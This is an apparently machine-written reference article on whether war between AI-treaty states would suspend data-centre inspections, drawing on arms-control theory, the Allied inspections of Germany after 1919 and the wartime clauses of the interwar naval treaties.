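# Armed conflict between treaty nations and the suspension of AI inspections

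## What AI inspections would check, and how war can stop them

As of December 2026, no international agreement in force lets inspectors check how a country builds or uses artificial intelligence, though researchers have proposed several. In the usual design, states would agree not to train AI systems above some limit and would open their data centres (the buildings that house the specialised chips that run AI) to inspectors who could confirm that they were complying. The two members that would matter most, the United States and China, are military rivals. If they fought each other, or if either fought another country, the inspections might stop just when each government most wanted to know what the other was doing.

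The vocabulary comes mostly from arms control. Verification is all the ways the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspection is one of these, in which people entitled to check compliance visit a site or are stationed there. If inspections stop, other forms of verification can continue. An inspection gap is a period when inspectors have no access to a site they are entitled to check. How much a gap matters depends on breakout time, the time a state needs to reach a prohibited capability once it decides to stop complying. A one-month gap is tolerable if breakout takes two years, but not if it takes three weeks.

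### The US-China talks

So far, the United States and China have only held talks on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. On 20 September, in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents that amount to national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept its export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce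 ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, held within their regular trade consultations.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that there was no formal AI agreement. A week later, Trump was rejecting calls to work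 with China on AI safety at all, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

In a warmer speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

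Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported no such agreement. It reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong for Guangming Online, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on guardrails on the day of the meeting but gave no details.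 By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of this provides for inspectors, chip declarations or data centre visits. The most specific promise, the one Bessent described, would be among the hardest to check, because a human's part in a military decision is not something an outsider can count.

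Work on AI inspections is also going on outside diplomacy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a model agreement to prevent superintelligence, hereafter the MIRI draft. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing frontier AI, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, in the newsletter amodo. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), surveyed the available methods. It found that they vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. The AI inspections described below are therefore designs, some of which nobody has tried at scale.

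### What inspectors would look for

An inspector's simplest job would be to find out how many AI chips a country has and where they are. Training a large model takes thousands of chips or more, running together for weeks or months. Chips are expensive physical objects with serial numbers, and few companies can make the best ones, so most proposals treat them the way nuclear agreements treat uranium.

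A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that serves as a common unit of count. Inspectors can use these units to calculate, from a count of chips, the most computation a site could have done. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents therefore cannot exceed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, whatever its owner reports. If an agreement capped a single training run at 10²⁶ FLOP, that site alone would need more than three years to reach the cap.

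Finding out what the chips are running is harder. The same hardware can train a new model, answer the public's questions or forecast the weather, so counting chips shows only what the site could do. Traffic between chips gives some indication of their use, because thousands of chips exchange data continuously in a large training run, whereas a model that answers users can run on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. Power use shows whether the machines are busy. Inspectors could also ask the operator for records of past work and rerun a sample to see whether the results agree. All of these checks bring outsiders close to things the host wants to protect, above all the models themselves.

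Inspecting only the data centres on a host's list would not reveal any that the host left off it. Other countries would have to find evidence of those sites from satellite pictures, electricity use, chip sales or informants, and then ask to inspect them. In arms control, a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation is called a challenge inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to request one.

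| Method | What it can show | Does the host have to consent? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | The number of chips, their serial numbers and how the operator has wired them together | Yes, for every visit |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anybody has opened a rack or moved equipment since the last visit | Yes, for installation and upkeep |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are busy, and whether their traffic resembles a large training run | Yes |
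| Chip-based reporting | Signed records, produced by the chip, of where it is or what it has run | Yes, in most designs; the host can also cut the connection |
| Satellites | New buildings, cooling equipment, power lines and waste heat | No |

Satellites are part of what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence that need no access to the other side's territory. They are the only method in the table that a host cannot end by withdrawing its consent. However, a satellite image of a building's roof gives little idea of what the chips inside are computing.

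The methods that need consent also depend on one another. Visits, seals, cameras and sensors together maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what is at a site. A seal is useful because an inspector later returns and finds it intact. If the host keeps inspectors away for long enough, batteries run down and storage fills up, and the record breaks even if nobody has cheated. Inspectors then have to start with a new count when they return.

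### How inspections end

Inspections can lapse in four ways, which look much the same from outside the building and have quite different consequences.

A party may lawfully suspend inspections, which means it stops performing some or all of its obligations for a time while the treaty continues to exist. Some treaties allow this in a wartime clause, which sets out what happens to obligations when a party is at war. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had one, and Britain used it in September 1939, when it went to war with Germany. The treaty still existed, and in principle Britain could have resumed its obligations.

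Withdrawal is more final because the party leaves the treaty, usually after a notice period. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 after six months' notice, and the remaining members lost their right to make observation flights over American territory. To regain that right, they would have to bring the United States into a treaty again.

A state can also refuse inspections without a legal basis. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, considers that Iran has no legal basis for refusing to admit its inspectors to enrichment plants bombed in June 2025. In such cases the obligation to admit inspectors still applies, so the other parties can complain of a breach, but a complaint does not give inspectors access.

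Finally, fighting may make it physically impossible for inspectors to reach a site. By the end of October 2013, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had visited 21 of the 23 sites that Syria had declared, but the civil war made the other two too dangerous to reach. Such a gap is not evidence of the host's intentions, although a host that wants to hide something may benefit from the fighting.

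Governments argue about which of the four has happened. A state that refuses access will usually prefer to call the refusal a suspension, and the classification affects how its partners may lawfully respond.

### Three kinds of conflict

The word "war" covers situations that put quite different strains on an inspection agreement.

In a war between treaty parties, the inspectors represent the enemy or an organisation to which the enemy belongs. India and Pakistan, which fought for four days in May 2025, exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January under a 1988 agreement. For an AI agreement, the obvious case is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at the same meeting in Shenzhen, according to Xiong's text.

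One party may instead be at war with a country outside the agreement. Russia was in this position after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's bases. Ukraine was not a party to the treaty, and American and Russian forces were not fighting each other, but the war damaged relations between the United States and Russia. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the United States called legally invalid.

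An attack can also target the inspected sites themselves. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA inspection. Such an attack can come from a treaty party or an outsider, with or without a wider war, and it may destroy the inspectors' seals and cameras along with the site.

The most direct conflicts do not reliably do the most damage to treaty cooperation. India and Pakistan exchanged their lists again in January 2026, eight months after shelling each other, while the United States and Russia lost their inspections without fighting each other. The comparison is not quite fair, since handing over a list is much easier than letting a foreign officer onto a missile base, but it is still a reason to consider each kind of conflict separately.

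### Why the evidence comes from older treaties

There are no AI inspections to study, so the evidence has to come from agreements that have been through a war or come close to one. Most of it comes from nuclear agreements, including the long record of IAEA safeguards, which check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons, and the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other. Under chemical weapons agreements, inspectors have worked in a country at war. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had only limits and exchanges of information, with no inspectors, but their drafters considered carefully what a party at war should be free to do. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, under which Indian and Pakistani commissioners tour works on shared rivers, is relevant because few other agreements have put officials of two such frequent enemies on each other's soil.

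The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Nuclear inspectors who return after a gap can reconstruct part of what they missed, because uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up years later and its quantities should match the records. A chip looks the same whether it has spent six months training a forbidden model or sitting idle, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy to another country within hours. Better methods also keep lowering the threshold of computing needed for a given AI capability, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a simple bomb stays about the same from one decade to the next.

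The location of chips also complicates inspections. A missile base stands on its owner's territory, but a company can rent chips in a third country. AsiaOne reported that the restrictions the US Commerce Department announced in the week of the Shenzhen summit covered Chinese firms' use of data centres overseas. Part of a warring state's computing might therefore be in a neutral country whose government had no reason to shut inspectors out. At home, the state would probably face more pressure to keep them out, because a large data centre could be sorting intelligence or planning supply routes when inspectors arrived, whereas most nuclear warheads sit unused through a conventional war.

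The older cases are more useful for understanding why a host government would refuse inspectors than for understanding the technology. A government at war has much the same reasons to keep foreigners out of a data centre as it once had to keep them out of a shipyard.

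## Why a state at war closes its sites to inspectors

An inspector who goes to a shipyard to count battleships also sees the dry docks, the fuel stores and the guards. The count reassures the inspector's government, but the other details would help that government plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this problem explains why states keep arming when an agreement to hold back would leave all of them richer. They found the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side look. They use the term "transparency-security trade-off" for the problem that the access which proves compliance also exposes what an enemy could attack.

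### The model step by step

Two states bargain over a dispute, period after period. State B might arm, and state A wants to prevent it. Each period runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, which could be a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the game.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open its sites to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
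3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to spend an amount *k* on arming in secret. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A then learns at once that B has new weapons.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B's sites are open. B can try again in the next period.

Monitoring costs nothing to run, and A never gets a false alarm. The most important assumption is that if conflict starts while B's sites are open, A does at least as well, and B no better, than if the sites had stayed closed.

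A deal holds only if B prefers complying to cheating in secret. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor, a little less than 1, S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and G is how much better off B would be with new weapons than under A's punishment. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds or because A detects a failed one. The right side is B's temptation to cheat.

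The faster a state can reach a forbidden capability, the more closely the other side has to watch it. For illustration, suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, and ignore discounting. A needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a failed attempt to arm if one attempt in ten succeeds, and at least a seven-in-eight chance if one in five succeeds.

Sometimes A's spies and satellites are good enough to reach the required level, and the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its sites, and the deal must meet a second condition. What A could gain by attacking an open B, plus what B could gain by closing its sites and then arming, must not exceed the total the two states have to share. If inspections reveal too much, A would rather use the information to attack than keep the deal. B can foresee this and shut the inspectors out first. This reveals B's intentions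 and brings immediate punishment, but A loses the advantage of fighting an opponent it has been inspecting.

A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness that satisfies A is below the maximum that is safe for B. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A responded. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's arming as soon as it began and would respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by agreeing to one.

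In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that when there is no deal, B keeps its sites closed even though A already knows that B is arming. They conclude that the concealment is "entirely about preserving advantage in conflict". A refusal to admit inspectors is thus weak evidence of cheating, because a complying state could have the same reason to refuse.

In this model the game ends when war begins, so applying it to inspections during a war is an inference. The inference seems safe in at least one respect, because a government that fears what inspectors might reveal to a possible attacker has more to fear once the attack has begun.

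### The historical evidence

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of cases. One was Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

Another was the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain was among those that refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. British ministers had France in mind, among others, since a leak could do damage even by reaching a friendly country that relied on a British guarantee against Germany.

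The third set came from the Cold War. Its best test is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the aim of the talks stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile-related sites at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The two governments then reached a deal, but the Soviet leadership had also changed, so the new inspection plan does not fully explain the agreement.

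The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. The cases are mostly about whether states sign agreements at all. A state that already admits inspectors has judged the leak tolerable in peacetime, so something has to change that judgement before it shuts them out.

### When civil and military uses look alike

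How much an inspection gives away depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts weapons technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors need more access when this is hard. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more a visit reveals about other things. The study covers 24 technologies, counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time.

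| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of checks |
| Hard to tell apart, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Several agreements, some with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many agreements, checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
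| Hard to tell apart, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft from 1970 | Almost none; the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems |

"Dual Use Deception" (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose other military secrets. Anti-satellite weapons fell into this category, and three rounds of talks on them between the superpowers failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". Civilian and military uses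 of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States accepted nuclear inspectors anyway, because a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about tanks, aircraft or troops.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable obstacles. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their data set has no AI cases, however, and they base their forecast on the idea that inspectors would need to see inside algorithms. Inspectors would need less access to count chips, so the forecast applies more strongly to the harder task of finding out what the chips are running.

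Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines a limited agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it. Monitors could also use the data needed to check a run's size to learn how quickly the host country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national-security work. The host also has to consider what an adversary might later extract from stored records with better AI.

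In Daley's account these problems reinforce one another. Fear of leaks leads the host to restrict what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of leaks. He argues that better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had made a similar argument about satellites, drones and AI as monitoring tools. It also pointed out that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted while they were at peace.

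### A rule for when inspections stop

The argument so far reduces to a simple rule. It is an illustration, and its units are invented. A state keeps inspections going while:

assurance + penalty for ending them > (chance of attack × damage from leaked information) + gain from unmonitored work

Assurance is the value of knowing that the other side is complying. A state usually gets this knowledge only by opening its own sites in return. The penalty is whatever other countries would do if the state stopped allowing inspections. Damage from leaked information is only the extra harm an attacker could do with what inspections revealed, so it is small if the enemy's satellites have already mapped a site completely.

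Suppose leaked information would add 30 units of damage if an attack came, and the other terms together favour inspection by 3 units. In peacetime, with a 2% chance of attack, the expected damage from the leak is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 units. That leaves a margin of 2.4 units in favour of inspections, so they continue. In a crisis that raises the chance of attack to 50%, the expected damage rises to 15 units and the state ends inspections. It would end them at any chance of attack above 10%. The state can do this without having cheated, and without any change in the treaty or the inspectors' conduct.

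War also changes the other terms. The gain from unmonitored work rises because the armed forces want more weapons or computing and want to develop them in secret. In a war between the parties, the penalty shrinks because an enemy that is already bombing a country can threaten little more. If the parties are not fighting each other, trade and diplomatic relations may survive, and the threat of losing them still acts as a penalty. The value of assurance can rise or fall. Each government has more reason to fear a secret advance by the other, but once one side has expelled inspectors, the other gets nothing in return for admitting them. If these changes cut the margin in the example from 3 units to 1, a 4% chance of attack would be enough to end inspections.

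The fear of leaks can also matter when the inspecting country is only helping one side of a war. In August 2022 the United States told Russia that it wanted to resume New START inspections within days, after a break that had begun with the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia suspended them, citing American restrictions on flights and visas. MacDonald (2022), in *Russia’s Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control*, suspected that Russia's real reason was that it did not want Americans at its military bases while the United States was supporting Ukraine. This is an analyst's inference, but it is consistent with a fear of leaks.

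Formal work on AI agreements has so far left out the risk of leaks from inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development that lasts until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from cooperating. In the paper's main example, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months, and doubling the cost of monitoring makes it unsustainable from the start. That cost includes only resources. If a government weighed the risk of leaks as heavily as the expense of monitoring, and the two simply added up, the pause in that example would never begin.

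### Reasons to keep the inspectors

Closing a site can raise the chance of attack, which the rule treats as fixed. An enemy that can no longer see inside may assume the worst and strike first. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials saw in the 1960s that nuclear inspections would reduce Moscow's reasons to attack by letting it confirm that Bonn was not building a bomb.

This can reverse the result of the example. If the chance of attack is 20%, the leak does 6 units of expected harm, which outweighs the margin of 3. Suppose, though, that expelling the inspectors would raise the chance to 25%, and that an attack would do 200 units of damage even without leaked information. Expulsion then adds 0.05 × 200 = 10 units of expected harm, and the state does better to let the inspectors stay. The effect is strongest in a crisis, because once the bombing has started, closing a site can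 do little to make an attack more likely.

A government may also keep inspections because it wants to go on watching its enemy. General John Hyten, who led the American nuclear forces, told Congress that he was "a big supporter" of New START, and MacDonald reports that US military leaders valued what they learned from it about Russian weapons. Such an arrangement lasts only while both sides think they are learning enough from it.

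Third states can add to the penalty. A country at war needs suppliers, lenders and votes at the United Nations, and some of the providers may care about the inspections. They would have unusual leverage in the case of AI because, as Daley notes, a working agreement would depend on other countries that host chips and cloud services. He suggests suspending access to markets as one response to a violation, but this would matter less to a belligerent that had already lost those markets through wartime sanctions.

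Finally, the presence of inspectors probably gives a site only weak protection. An attacker risks killing foreign nationals and angering their governments, but it can warn the inspectors to leave, and their employer may withdraw them when fighting looks likely. Equipment and periodic visits offer even less protection. The Osirak reactor, for example, was bombed while it was under IAEA inspection.

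### What would change the result for AI

The result in the example depends most on how much damage leaked information would do. For a data centre, that damage depends heavily on whether armed forces use the site, as they increasingly do. According to Georgia Tech, the US military has used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis and operational support during its operations in Venezuela and Iran, usually through a secure Amazon cloud.

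Data centres have also become targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month (NDTV, *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*). Iranian state television said the strikes on Amazon were meant to identify what the centres did for enemy forces. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found no public evidence that any military was using those particular buildings, but explained that, on the prevailing legal view, military use of part of a building can make the whole building a lawful target.

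An attacker could use an inspector's records to identify the buildings that do military work. If military work doubled the leak damage in the example to 60 units, the tipping point would fall from a 10% chance of attack to 5%. Records showing that a site did only civilian work might give it some protection, since an attacker who is unsure about a site is supposed to treat it as civilian. But a list of civilian sites would also help the attacker work out where the military ones were.

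Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military computing away from inspected sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from sensitive military installations. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar separation. Coe and Vaynman observe that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. For AI, the separation would be hard to maintain in a long war, when a government short of computing power would turn to its largest civilian clusters. It could move military work there by changing the software, and might shut inspectors out before anyone outside knew about the move.

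The alternative is to reveal less at each site. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning a system that reports whether a run complies and lets the host check that no other information left the building. If such a system cut the leak damage in the example from 30 units to 5, the expected damage would be only 2.5 units even with a 50% chance of attack, and inspections would continue. He calls it "conjecture" whether anyone can build one that withstands a hostile state. A neutral inspectorate that reported only compliance or violation might achieve something similar, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may fear enemy agents among the inspectors.

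Better information from outside would also help, by reducing how much inspectors need to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared images and public records among the ways to find hidden data centres, and these could replace some searches on the ground.

The rule also leaves out the harm that leaked AI secrets can do in peacetime. Information about a missile base mostly does harm if somebody attacks the base, but a stolen model or training method helps a rival even without an attack. If inspections exposed secrets worth 4 units to a competitor, the margin of 3 in the example would disappear, and the host would refuse inspectors even before a war.

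## Naval limits, gas and the inspectors in Germany, 1919-1945

The Allies imposed arms inspectors on Germany after the First World War. The German delegation at Versailles had asked for disarmament without international supervision, but the Allies refused to negotiate. The peace treaty of June 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It also created three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air force. The army commission (hereafter the Control Commission) worked in Germany until January 1927. Its inspections stopped for about twenty months after two of the inspecting countries sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.

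### What the Control Commission could do

Few inspectors have had wider formal powers than the Allied inspectors in Germany. Article 205 let them go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, and Germany had to supply documents, labour and liaison officers and pay the whole cost, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. But the German government did the disarming, and the inspectors only checked it. When they found a violation, they had to ask the Allied governments to press Germany to comply, as Burns and Urquidi (1968) explain in *Disarmament in Perspective*.

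General Nollet, the French president of the Control Commission, counted 337 officers and about 700 other ranks on its staff. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) reports that the inspectors made 33,381 visits in 39½ months of work, or about 28 a day, but General Morgan, a British member, thought the staff far too small.

The inspectors also started late, because the treaty came into force more than six months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, the German army demobilised with no inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and Germany said it had destroyed others. The Allies never established how many weapons Germany had held at the start, so they could not calculate how many were missing.

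The inspectors also had trouble deciding what counted as a weapon. Morgan asked whether a field kitchen was war material. General Bingham, who ran the armaments section, found that the machines for making sporting rifles and military rifles were practically the same. German liaison officers delayed visits, and the inspectors began paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped find.

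The work still produced results. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to a *New York Times* count that Tanner quotes. He gives much of the credit to an ultimatum of May 1921, in which the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr.

### The Ruhr and the inspection gap

French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr on 11 January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. The dispute was about money and coal, and neither side declared war. The threat of occupation had earlier helped the inspectors, but Germany answered the occupation itself with passive resistance. This included shutting the inspectors out by refusing to cooperate with any inspection in which French or Belgian officers took part.

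Germany refused only the French and Belgian officers, two of the five nationalities on the Control Commission, and three visits went ahead without them in 1923. Britain then agreed not to continue without its allies, presumably because it cared more about a common front than about what its officers could learn alone, and inspections stopped. In May 1923 a War Office minister, asked in Parliament about German disarmament, gave the German army's strength as it was just before the occupation (Hansard, 1923).

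Germany gave up passive resistance in September 1923, but inspections did not resume in full for almost another year. Inspectors made visits on 10 and 12 January 1924 and met some violence. Germany had agreed to these visits on the understanding that they would be the last, after which the League of Nations would take over. But the Allies insisted on a general inspection, and on 28 May they gave Germany thirty days to accept. In a June report headlined *German Armaments*, *The Times* defended the demand on the grounds that Allied officers had thought eighteen months earlier that disarmament was almost complete, but needed to look again after such a gap.

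Germany accepted on the last day, after a change of government in France and with a new reparations plan close to agreement. It then bargained over how the inspectors would return. According to *Time*, Chancellor Marx wanted a month's delay to let public anger subside, and he wanted the inspectors to visit factories first and leave the general inventory of arms as late as possible. The Allies hoped to start on 20 July and finish by the end of September (*To Control Germany*). Instead, the inspection ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925.

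### What the inspectors found

The general inspection involved more than 2,000 visits. Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95% of cases, while Burns and Urquidi stress that most of the old violations remained and that the inspectors found many new ones. Both can be true, because the other 5% included some of the things most useful for building a larger army later.

In September 1922, before the gap in inspections, the Allies had made five complaints. Four were still on their list in January 1925: militarised police, unconverted arms factories, surplus weapons and Germany's failure to pass required laws. The list also had two new complaints: the army had rebuilt its banned General Staff under another name, and it was training short-term recruits, who could form a reserve well beyond the permitted 100,000 men. By June 1925 the list had grown to thirteen headings.

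The Allies could still penalize Germany for noncompliance. Their troops were due to leave the northern Rhineland on 10 January 1925 but stayed for another year. In October 1925 the arms manufacturer Krupp finally began demolishing its large gunmaking plants. After the Locarno treaties of 1925, the Allies wanted better relations with Germany, so they accepted incomplete compliance and withdrew the Control Commission in January 1927. The League then had the right to investigate but never carried out an inspection in Germany.

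### Did the gap help Germany rearm?

The gap helped Germany less than one might expect, mainly because the most important secret projects had begun while inspectors were still free to travel. General von Seeckt, the army's commander, had spread the General Staff's work across several offices by 1922. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague that kept up with submarine technology. Inspectors had the right to visit any point in Germany, but this did not help them detect work in the Soviet Union or the Netherlands. AI inspectors would face the same difficulty with chips rented abroad.

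Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that secret rearmament increased after 1923 but that no significant violation escaped the inspectors. The second conclusion seems too generous to the inspectors, since Burns and Urquidi also report that the Allies did not know about Germany's early work with the Soviet Union, which became public only in 1926. They also concede that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians. Their conclusion is more convincing for activity inside Germany.

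Germany's clearest gain from the gap in inspections was probably in training. During the Ruhr crisis the army trained thousands of short-term volunteers, in units that became known as the Black Reichswehr. Inspectors who returned in 1924 could find a gun hidden in 1923 and have it destroyed, but they could not undo a soldier's training. An AI model trained during a gap in inspections would pose a similar problem.

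Germany was also far from able to fight a major war, so a twenty-month gap in inspections posed little danger to the Allies. Germany began rearming on a large scale only after Hitler took power in 1933, six years after the inspectors had left.

### The wartime clauses of the naval treaties

The victors accepted limits on their own navies but no inspectors. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The Second London Treaty of 1936, which Britain, the United States and France signed, dropped the limits on fleet size and kept limits on the size of individual ships and their guns. It also required members to announce their building programmes every year and to give details of each ship at least four months before starting work on it. Both treaties included provisions for war.

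| | Washington Treaty, Article XXII | Second London Treaty, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could suspend first | Any member at war | Any member at war |
| Test | The war affects its naval defence, in its own opinion | It considers its naval needs "materially affected" |
| Notice | Before suspending, with no waiting period | "Promptly", with a list of the obligations suspended |
| What it could suspend | Everything except Articles XIII and XVII | Any or all obligations |
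| What the others could do | Consult, then suspend too if they could not agree | The same |
| How long it lasted | Until hostilities ended | Until a date the members would agree after the war |

Both clauses left the decision to the country at war. No court or vote could overrule it, and the enemy did not have to be a member of the treaty. The Washington Treaty protected two narrow articles from suspension. A member could not turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships, or seize for its own use a warship it was building for another country.

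The 1936 clause was looser in two respects. It exempted no obligations from suspension, and suspended obligations did not resume automatically when the fighting stopped. A member at war could exceed the limits at once. In peacetime, however, a member that wanted to respond to an oversized ship built by a country outside the treaty normally had to consult the other members for three months first, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

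### How the 1936 clause worked in 1939

Britain used Article 24 to suspend all its treaty obligations on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany. In its note, preserved in a letter from the U.S. Department of State (1939), Britain cited "the state of war which exists with Germany" but did not explain how the treaty's limits affected its naval defence. Press reports such as the Gisborne Herald's *Treaties Denounced* (1939) wrongly described the suspension as a denunciation. France suspended the treaty on 10 September in a similarly brief note, quoted by the American ambassador, Bullitt (1939), in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*.

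The United States was neutral, and the treaty required it to consult the other members before deciding what to do. On 21 September Secretary of State Cordell Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*, told his ambassador to ask what France intended. In the same telegram, he announced that the United States meant to suspend the treaty too. Hull (1939) recorded in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that the United States did so on 2 October, again for every obligation.

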